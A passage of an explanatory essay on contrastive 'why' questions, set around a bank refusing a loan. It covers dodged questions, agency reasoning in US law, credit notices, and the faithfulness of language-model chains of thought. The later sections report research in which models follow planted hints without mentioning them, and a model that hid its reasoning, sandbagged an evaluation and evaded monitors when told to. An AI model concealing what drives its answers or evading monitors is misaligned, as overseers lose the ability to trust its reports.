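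The two kinds of expectation were hard to separate because they correlated at 0.86. The experiment also had no real questioner, so it shows which foil people attribute to someone but not how often they are right. Participants had to assume that the questioner knew exactly what they knew. The officer can't assume this about Mira, since she knows about her brother and the officer may not.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ran each model fifty times on every scenario and compared its most common choice of foil with the most common human choice:

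| Model | Scenarios in which it matched people |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 |

Random guessing among three options would produce about five matches, so the two larger models did fairly well and the two small ones did little or no better than chance.

Models' answers about what could have happened instead also predicted their choice of foil much less well than people's answers did. They accounted for 37% of the variation for GPT-5.2 and 67% for people. In a second analysis, which tried to predict individual choices, none of the three measures did better for any model than treating all options as equally likely.

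Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models don't choose foils based on what could have happened instead, even when their choices match people's. That may be right, but the second analysis heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, which puts a model that gives the same letter nearly every time at a disadvantage. The models also had to reply with one letter, without reasoning in writing first. Newer models have since overtaken all four, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's best systems would do.

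For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who put why-questions to chatbots may need to state the foil.

### When listeners miss the switch

Listeners can lose track of a question even when it is asked aloud. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, report four experiments with a mock political debate. The moderator asked one speaker about either health care, illegal drugs or the War on Terror, and the speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Afterwards, listeners had to pick the topic of the question from a list of four.

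In the first experiment, 85% of listeners picked the right question when it had been about health care, but only 45% did when it had been about drugs. Most of those who were wrong thought the speaker had been asked about health care, as if his answer had replaced the question in their memory.

People's memory of the question depended on what they were listening for. Of those who heard the question about drugs, 39% remembered it when given no particular instructions, 25% when told to consider how much they liked the speakers, and 69% when told to check whether the speakers answered their questions. Rogers and Norton think listeners normally pay attention to whether they like and trust a speaker, and assume he is answering the question.

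The second experiment added the War on Terror, and asked listeners to rate the speaker from 1 to 6 on qualities such as honesty:

| Topic of the question | Listeners who remembered it | Average rating of the speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health care | 82% | 3.46 |
| Illegal drugs | 54% | 3.28 |
| War on Terror | 70% | 2.75 |

When the speaker answered a question about terrorism by talking about health care, the dodge was too obvious and hurt his ratings. Talking about health care in reply to a question about drugs barely hurt them. In the third experiment, listeners rated him higher when he answered the wrong question smoothly (3.24) than when he answered the right one with a lot of "um"s and "uh"s (2.78).

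In the fourth experiment, showing the question on the screen while the speaker talked raised the share of listeners who remembered the question about drugs from 39% to 88%.

Remembering a question isn't the same as noticing that somebody has dodged it. In the second experiment, listeners who remembered the question about terrorism rated the speaker much lower than those who had forgotten it, but listeners who remembered the question about drugs didn't rate him any lower. Perhaps they thought he had more or less answered, because drug addiction is partly a matter of health care. The memory figures also varied a lot between experiments, with the same clip giving 67% in the third and 39% in the fourth. So it seems too strong to say, as Rogers and Norton do in The Jury Expert, that observers "appear to rarely notice" any but the most outrageous dodges.

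The officer's reply about Mira's income should work well as a dodge because it concerns the same loan and the same bank as her question about her brother. She might notice the switch more easily if the bank's letters had to quote the customer's question above the answer, but the quotation would need to include the contrast with her brother. Rogers and Norton warn that television captions are often as vague as "the economy", which may make it easier to dodge the question. A heading such as "Your question about your loan" would be too vague in the same way.

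### Software that answers "why X instead of F?"

An explanation can also be hard to use because it answers too many questions at once. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tries to avoid this in software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent has a tree of goals, with different ways of achieving each goal, and explains an action by tracing the path it took through the tree.

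Suppose an agent wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get some from the kitchen, get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or buy some at a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If you ask why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
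- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If you ask the agent why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the explanation includes only that it had its own card and preferred to use it. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the agent's reasons for wanting kitchen coffee don't explain the choice. Winikoff's method finds the point where the two courses of action diverge and leaves out most of what they share. If the user doesn't name an alternative, or foil, the agent includes whatever would help answer the question for at least one possible foil. If the agent never fetched the card, the right reply is that it didn't.

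Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanations had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became.

He then tested the explanations on people and analysed responses from 104 of them. They read about three situations involving a robot making pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. They preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

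In one of the situations where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." This would be a good answer to why it used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, which is the foil Winikoff had chosen. But a reader might well have wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment. Only the full explanation mentions that the first side was ready.

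The drone has a similar problem. It heads for a charging station because its battery is low, but it explains that it headed there instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. The full explanation mentions the low battery, which is what most people would want to know.

People trusted both systems more after contrastive explanations than after full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, the pancake flip and the drone with the low battery, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations reduce confidence.

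This is a bad result if the system did the right thing, as Winikoff's did. But confidence isn't always a good measure of an explanation. If the officer truthfully told Mira that he had refused her because of her accent, she would rightly become less confident in his decision.

Much like Besch and Gerstenberg, Winikoff advises that the foil must match what the user expects, and that one way to ensure this is to let users state it.

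### Whose question counts?

If Mira and the officer have different questions in mind, we need to decide which question his answer should address. Suppose Mira mentioned her brother when she phoned the bank, and then wrote to ask, "Why did you refuse me?" She means why the bank refused her and not her brother. But the clerk who answered the phone didn't make a note of the call, so the officer thinks she is asking why he refused her rather than lending her the full amount.

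Asking why the officer refused her outright instead of offering a smaller loan would help her more than either of these questions. The bank makes small loans to people with her income, but she has never heard of them.

Each question has a different answer. Her brother got a loan because a colleague waived the minimum income for him as a favour. The officer refused her the full loan because her income is too low, and he didn't offer her a small one because he never thought of it. He writes back that her income is below the minimum.

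If we go by what Mira meant, he hasn't answered her. This seems the natural standard, since she is the one who wants to know something, but other people can't be expected to answer a question she has kept to herself. Roberts's *Solving for interpretation* describes the context of a conversation in terms of people's *publicly evident* intentions. That suggests judging the answer by what a listener could have gathered from what Mira said. The officer couldn't have gathered that she meant her brother, but the bank could have, because she told the clerk.

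If we go by what the officer took her to mean, he has answered her question correctly. This matters when deciding whether to blame him, since he was honest and simply misunderstood. But it can't decide whether a question has been answered, because then misunderstanding a question would be as good as answering it. Some misunderstandings are also convenient. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may favour foils for which they have a coherent explanation, though they haven't tested this. An officer with a good explanation of the income rule and none for his colleague's favour may find it easy to believe that Mira is asking about the rule.

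If we go by her interests, he should have told her about small loans. People often don't know enough to ask the question that matters most to them, and someone in the officer's position can help. But he could also use her interests as an excuse to answer whatever he likes. A politician who replies to a question about drugs by talking about health care may sincerely believe that health care matters more to the voters.

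The questioner's role is sometimes a better guide. An auditor's job is to check whether the officer treats applicants consistently, so if the auditor asks why he refused Mira, he should explain how Mira's case compares with others, even if the auditor didn't explicitly ask for a comparison. The law also determines the question for some decisions.

In Mira's case, the best solution is to start with what she evidently meant and use her interests to decide what to add. Once the bank finds out about the phone call, it should tell her what it can about the different treatment of her brother, and that she could apply for a small loan. Telling her only about the small loan might be more useful to her, but she would still wonder about her brother.

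### Rejecting a question without dodging it

As van Fraassen's theory holds, the officer should reject Mira's question if he knows it has a false presupposition, for instance because the bank refused her brother too. If he doesn't know the answer, he should say so and perhaps find out who does.

He may also know the answer and have good reason not to share it. Her brother's file is presumably confidential, so he could legitimately tell her, "I can't discuss another customer's application."

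Mira can tell from each of these replies that she hasn't received the answer she wanted, and why. She can then dispute the reason, for example by sending a copy of her brother's loan agreement, or ask somebody else. If the officer dodges the question by repeating her income, she may think he has answered it and stop asking. A reply that fails to answer the question is a dodge only if the speaker knows which question he has been asked and offers something else as if it were the answer. So the person who mentioned the supermarket wasn't dodging, and neither is an officer who misunderstands the question.

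Dodging isn't always wrong. In Rogers and Norton's example, someone asks coworkers what they think of a new outfit, and a dodge may spare everyone some awkwardness. But Mira may make decisions about money based on what the officer tells her.

A rejection can also be dishonest. The officer might tell Mira that "the real question" is whether the bank should lend to people who can't afford it. This sounds like a correction, even though he has found nothing wrong with her question and would just rather discuss a different one. Or he might cite confidentiality to avoid admitting that the bank makes exceptions. Confidentiality may prevent him from saying why her brother got a loan, but he could still tell her that staff sometimes waive the minimum and explain how to ask for a waiver.

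## When the law fixes the question a decision-maker must answer

Mira and the officer can argue about which question he should answer. A government official usually has less room to argue, because a statute sets the question and often lists the relevant factors. American courts have been checking officials' stated reasons against such questions for more than eighty years. They have developed several tests, and an agency can pass one and fail another.

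### Judging an agency on its own grounds

A court that reviews a federal agency's decision considers only the grounds on which the agency acted. The US Supreme Court set this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

The managers of a company that owned water and gas utilities wanted to reorganise it and needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. While the Commission was considering their plans, they bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. Under their latest plan, these shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission approved the plan only on condition that the managers gave up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It accepted that they had bought the shares openly and at a fair price, but thought the courts had long forbidden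 people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

The Supreme Court found that the courts had never forbidden it to company managers. By then, the Commission's lawyers were defending the order on another ground, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the Commission knew from experience how much this matters. The Court agreed that the Commission had the power to act on such considerations. But the Commission hadn't done so, and the Court judged the order by what the Commission did, "not by what it might have done".

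The test is therefore whether the ground on which the agency acted supports what it did. The lawyers had given a decent answer to a different question, whether anyone could justify an order like this.

Appeal courts are more lenient with lower courts, and uphold a correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason. Stack (2007) adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. The difference seems to depend on who is entitled to answer the question. An appeal court can find the right legal ground itself, so sending the case back would waste time. But Congress asked the Commission, not the judges, to decide what is fair to investors. If the judges had upheld the order on the lawyers' ground, they would have been answering for the Commission.

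Justice Black dissented. He thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and that the US Supreme Court was merely asking it to "use more words". He was right about the result, as the Commission reconsidered and again ruled against the managers. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), the Court upheld the new decision. The managers had gained four years' delay, but the Commission had now made the judgment that its lawyers had earlier tried to make for it.

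The rule is stricter than the one we would apply to Mira's officer, whose income figure may be a good reason even if he finds it afterwards. The reason the lawyers gave later for the Commission's order may have been equally good, but the Court declined to consider it.

### The factors that bear on the statute's question

The reason an agency itself gives for a decision can still leave out something important, as happened in the US Supreme Court case *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983).

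In 1977, the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to start fitting new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect passengers without any action on their part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, however, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and passengers could easily and permanently detach most of these belts. NHTSA decided that the requirement might do little for safety and would cost about $1 billion, so it withdrew the requirement altogether.

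The Court replied that if detachable belts don't work, that is a reason to stop accepting them, but not to give up on airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Yet NHTSA's explanation didn't contain a single sentence about requiring airbags alone. The carmakers' lawyers suggested some objections to airbags in court, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but under the rule in *Chenery* these came too late.

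The Court held that NHTSA had to consider airbags because the existing standard already accepted them. It didn't ask the agency to discuss every alternative that somebody might think of, which no agency can do. The holding partly answers the question of which alternatives belong in the comparison, because it implies that a decision-maker should at least consider those its own rules already contain. By that standard, Mira's officer should have considered a small loan, since the bank's rules allow one.

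More generally, the Court held that an agency normally acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that is implausible or contradicts its own evidence. Congress sets the agency's question, as the bank sets the officer's, and the test is whether the agency reasoned from the considerations that bear on that question. For car safety, those considerations include the safety data and what is practicable, and Congress meant safety to come first.

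Pierce (2026) describes this as a demanding version of the duty to give reasons, although the Court called its own review "narrow". The justices disagreed about how demanding it should be. All nine thought NHTSA should have explained why it rejected airbags, but they split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA had said it couldn't reliably predict even a five-point rise in belt use. The majority objected that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore seatbelts some of the time, and once one of them reconnected an automatic belt, it would keep working until somebody detached it. The other four justices thought NHTSA had adequately explained that any increase would be too small to be worth the cost.

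The majority let NHTSA decide how much difference inertia makes. But the majority had to judge for itself that inertia was important enough to discuss, so it could hardly avoid forming a view of the merits.

### Was that the real reason?

An agency might satisfy both tests with a reason that played no part in its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether this matters.

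In March 2018, the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had advised him to use other agencies' records instead, and predicted that the question would lower the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1%. But those records had gaps, so the Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the question, compared with 13.8 million with it. Chief Justice Roberts and four other justices held that Ross's decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained".

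Roberts then joined the remaining four justices in sending the decision back to the Commerce Department, because the explanation didn't match what had happened. Ross had started working on the citizenship question about a week after he took office, and nothing suggests that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request the data. Eventually Ross himself approached the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter asking for the question, and the Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

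Here the Court was asking whether the stated reason was the real reason for the decision. It rejected a decision whose *only* stated reason seemed to be contrived. It did not rule out asking about citizenship in a census, and it accepted that officials can arrive with a policy in mind, look for support for it, and have political reasons they don't mention.

Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. In his view, the evidence showed at most that Ross had reasons besides voting rights. Justice Alito went further in a passage quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, denying that judges have any authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were his "real reasons".

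One can sympathise with them, since better data would help enforce the Voting Rights Act whatever Ross was thinking. But the majority pointed out that agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them. If a decision didn't depend on the stated reason, examining that reason is a poor check on the decision. If somebody had shown that the Justice Department didn't need the data, Ross's staff would presumably have looked for another rationale.

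The government soon dropped the citizenship question, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought likely to make the remaining challenges moot.

Courts can rarely apply this test, because judges normally don't inquire into an official's thinking without strong evidence of bad faith, and in this case they had over 12,000 pages of internal documents. If Mira's officer were a federal official who disliked her accent but cited her income, a court wouldn't fault him under *Chenery*, because her income is the ground he gave. Under *State Farm*, it might fault him for ignoring small loans, but not for lying. To show that her accent was the real reason, she would need evidence that he probably never wrote down.

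### The principal reasons for refusing a loan

Private banks don't have to pass these tests, but American lenders must explain their refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender can include them in the refusal or tell her that she has sixty days to ask for them. It can't just say that she didn't meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

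A reply of that sort may be true. If the bank tells Mira that she fell short of its standards, it has explained the refusal in a way, but she could have guessed that. She wants to know which standard, and the officer tells her by saying "income". The regulation's sample form lists insufficient income for the amount of credit requested as one of its reasons.

According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reason must also be accurate, describing a factor that the lender actually considered. So if the officer refused Mira because of her accent, a notice that gives her income as the reason is false. An honest notice might get the bank into worse trouble, since the Act forbids discrimination by national origin. Every lender has to give its real reason in the notice, whereas courts ask only in unusual circumstances whether an agency's stated reason was the real one.

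The lender needn't explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It needn't compare Mira with her brother, and she wouldn't necessarily learn what income would have been enough. She might guess from the phrase "for the amount of credit requested" that she could ask for less.

If the bank uses a scoring system, it also has to work out which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary allows several methods. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another is to compare her with the average for all applicants. Suppose the scores are as follows:

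| Factor | Mira's points | Average among those who only just passed | Average among all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| Savings | 10 | 18 | 34 |

Compared with people who only just passed, Mira lost 15 points on income and 8 on savings, so income comes first. Compared with all applicants, she lost 16 on income and 24 on savings, so savings come first. Both methods are lawful and use the same scores. As in van Fraassen's theory, the contrast class affects which reason counts as the main one, and Mira may never find out which class the bank used.

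### Explaining an automated assessment in Europe

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to do. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

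According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because she may not be able to understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or the supervisory authority, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

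A paragraph of the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* requires an explanation of the procedure that turned the person's data into a specific result, such as a credit profile. A general brochure about credit scoring would therefore not be enough. If the customer really had a good score, even a correct account of how Dun & Bradstreet calculated it would not explain why the operator refused her.

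Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to that question. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The right could help Mira if the officer made the final decision himself but relied on a score from an AI system. The bank would then have to explain what the score contributed to the decision, not just how it was calculated.

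She may have to wait to use Article 86, though, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to systems like credit scoring. Article 86 isn't one of the postponed duties, but it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it for a credit decision before December 2027.

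### "With 300 more a month, we would have accepted you"

The Court of Justice mentions two kinds of information: an account of the procedure and a statement of what would have changed the result. Computer scientists call the second a *counterfactual explanation*. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, connect this kind of distinction with two questions about an automated decision. The answer to "Why?" is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are, and the answer to "Why not?" is the smallest change that would have led to a different decision.

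Suppose Mira tries a second bank, where software approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions:

- an income of at least 2,000 a month
- savings of at least 5,000
- an address in a district where few people default.

Mira earns 1,700 a month, has saved 6,000 and lives in a district that counts against her, so the bank's software rejects her application. The bank writes, "With 300 more a month, we would have accepted you."

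This is true, and it is useful if she can earn more. But the bank would also have accepted her on the same income if she had lived in another district, and it chose to mention the less embarrassing change. An answer to "Why?" would have to include both her low income and her address, because it took both to guarantee that she would be refused.

Geibinger and colleagues explain that an answer to "Why?" must include something from each possible answer to "Why not?" An applicant who had the complete list of counterfactuals could therefore work out what guaranteed the refusal. If the bank sends her only one, she can't work it out from that.

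Suppose her brother applied too. He has the same income and savings but lives in a different district, and the software accepted him. The sentence about 300 a month can't explain the difference, since he doesn't earn 300 more either. Geibinger and colleagues propose explaining such comparisons by separating what differs between two cases from the background they share. Here the difference is the district, which was decisive because both applicants have a low income and sufficient savings.

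An account of the procedure answers "How did you reach this decision?" Mira would learn all three conditions and whether she met each one. With a rule this simple, she could work out the counterfactuals herself. She could also notice that the bank had an old address for her, or object to its using addresses at all. With a score that combines hundreds of variables, she probably couldn't work out what to change, so a counterfactual would give her information that the account of the procedure didn't.

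Neither kind of explanation justifies the rule. The bank could describe its procedure perfectly and calculate every counterfactual correctly without giving any reason why a person's neighbours should affect her chances of a loan. For that, Mira would have to ask something like the question in *State Farm*, whether the district is relevant to what the bank is supposed to decide.

A counterfactual about her last application also doesn't guarantee that the next one will succeed. She might spend a year finding another 300 a month and then learn that the minimum has gone up to 2,200. If the bank had told her about the district, she could have challenged the refusal in the meantime.

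## What a language model's stated reasoning can and cannot show

The software at Mira's second bank followed a rule with three conditions, so anyone who knew the rule could work out why it rejected her. A language model doesn't contain a rule that people can look up. Suppose a third bank gives her file to one, and it recommends refusing her and writes a paragraph of reasons. Three questions we might ask about that paragraph:

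- Does it support the recommendation?
- Does it report what produced the recommendation?
- Does it tell Mira what she asked?

The answers can differ even in simple cases. Suppose a user asks a model what 17 × 24 is and says he got 408. The model replies that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. This calculation proves that 408 is correct. But if the model adopted the user's figure and wrote a calculation to match, the calculation isn't how it arrived at the answer. And if the user then asks why the model told him 418 yesterday, repeating the calculation won't explain the earlier answer.

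Researchers call a rationale *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the output, and *plausible* if it convinces its readers. The calculation is plausible whether or not the model used it, but it is unfaithful if the model copied the user's answer. In that case, "You said 408, and I went along with it" would be faithful, but it wouldn't convince anyone who doubted the user's arithmetic. Plausibility also differs from support, because a hurried reader may accept a calculation with a mistake in it, and readers may not be convinced by a correct proof they can't follow.

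Many models write a *chain of thought*, a text of intermediate reasoning, before their final answer, and companies now train *reasoning models* to write long ones. The model has both the chain and the user's message available when it produces its answer, so either can affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes two paths. Information in the message can reach the answer through the chain or by a shortcut that leaves no trace in the chain. If the user's 408 reached the answer by the shortcut, the calculation may have made no difference.

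### Planting a hint

It is hard to test whether a rationale is faithful, because we usually don't know what produced the answer. Researchers deal with this by introducing a cause themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. Then they pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask again, starting with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model doesn't switch to C, they leave the question out. If it does, they infer that the hint changed its answer. Another language model then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, and if so, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

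This is a test of contrastive explanation. The chain may list good grounds for C, but the same grounds were available when the model answered A. On their own, they can't explain why it now says C rather than A, just as Mira's income can't explain why the bank treated her differently from her brother. (Some switches may have nothing to do with the professor, since a small change of wording can tip a close decision.)

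Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased the prompts, for example by making the answers follow a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an expert. The models, which are now several generations old, followed these cues without mentioning them, much as the shoppers never mentioned where the stockings were.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, repeated the test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints just to be brief. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led a model to exploit hints more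 often, it still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to twelve reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

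How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged "consistency" hints in 35.5% of cases and hints that appealed to the user's opinion in 53.9%. Cornish and Rogers, whose study Young also describes, found an even larger difference on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and less than 2% of helpful ones. So none of these percentages should be treated as a model's general level of honesty.

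The percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the hints about the user's opinion, the results of some of the methods matched barely more often than chance would predict.

Young also reports that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. That may be too strong, because the search would also count a chain in which the model mentions the professor only to say that it will ignore him, and final answers normally leave out most of the chain. Whatever the reason, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

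Researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse. Suppose it answers yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be bad, and a general tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than the arguments do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models do better than others on such tests but still aren't entirely faithful.

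### Editing the chain

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it and checking whether the answer changes too. Suppose they change 17 × 4 = 68 in the model's calculation to 17 × 4 = 78. If the model now answers 418, it was relying on the chain. If it still answers 408, it may have got the answer some other way, or it may have noticed the mistake.

As Young recounts, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models in 2023 by cutting their chains of reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. The effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. A more drastic edit replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the chain apparently wasn't needed for that answer. More recently, researchers have made a model unlearn a single step of its reasoning by adjusting the model itself, then checked whether it answers differently without writing a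 chain.

Editing a chain shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the chain includes everything else the answer depends on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires a faithful chain to be sufficient, necessary and complete, which are separate properties. The calculation for 17 × 24 is sufficient, since anyone can get 408 from it, but it isn't necessary if the model would have produced 408 without it. A chain can also be necessary but incomplete, if the model uses both the chain and something in the prompt that the chain leaves out.

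An answer that stays the same after an edit is also hard to interpret when the model could have reached it in two ways. The same problem arises with an officer who disliked Mira's accent but would have refused her for her income anyway.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more general complaint by Parcalabescu and Frank that the existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

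### When a rationale leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model performs a huge number of operations simultaneously, so any account of its computation in a few sentences has to leave things out. They ran the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the chains failed. They then applied the other tests to the failed chains. Replacing these chains with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. For one model, unlearning a step changed the answer in at least half the cases where they could apply that test. Many chains that never mention the hint therefore still seem to be connected with the answer.

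Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated how likely it was that at least one out of a given number mentioned the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint and sixteen chains, the probability was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Adding chains hardly raised it for hints that the researchers had hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness in the professor case is incompleteness.

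The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each chain had an independent one-in-eight chance of mentioning the professor, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one chain in sixteen mentioned him. Someone who asks once sees only one chain, which probably won't mention him. If an official told only one applicant in eight his real reason, brevity wouldn't excuse withholding it from the other seven.

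Their other argument is more convincing. They used a statistical method that separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain, and found that a hint can affect the answer partly through a chain that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to examine option C more closely and find a real argument for it. The chain would then leave out why the model looked at C, but it wouldn't be false, and the argument in it would help explain the answer.

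Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student who wants to know if C is correct needs only the argument. An examiner who wants to know whether the model would have chosen C without help needs to know about the professor, so a chain of thought that leaves him out doesn't answer her question, even if everything in it is true. If the model adds that only the argument influenced its choice, that claim is false.

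### Looking inside, and reading for trouble

Some researchers try to examine the computation directly. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the internal state behind each word of a chain of thought into readable concepts and track how these develop from layer to layer. They then train a classifier to recognise where the written reasoning diverges from the computation. The result is promising, but a readable account of the computation is itself a kind of rationale, so someone has to check that it is faithful too.

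Another method uses *probes*, small programs that predict something about a model's behaviour from its internal state. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes can predict whether a model will use a hint before it writes any of its chain. Their predictions are as accurate as those of another language model that reads the whole chain. The model could still make up its mind by reasoning, just as the officer might decide by reading Mira's file even if a colleague who knows him well could predict his decision before he opens it.

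Companies also read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. A chain can be useful for this without being fully faithful, as long as it reveals the misbehavior. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. It requires that the model be bad at hiding its misbehavior, or at least not try to hide it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's monitorability had decreased. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits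 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. So the results show that Astra can hide its reasoning when told to, not that it often does. A chain of thought with no sign of misbehavior would be fairly good evidence that there was none if the model couldn't control what it wrote there. Astra's ability to do so makes that evidence weaker, because the model might write the same chain while misbehaving.

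Astra uses a looped design, in which the model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Some safety researchers worry more about later models. Fortune (2026) reports that several experts feared other companies would take this design further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

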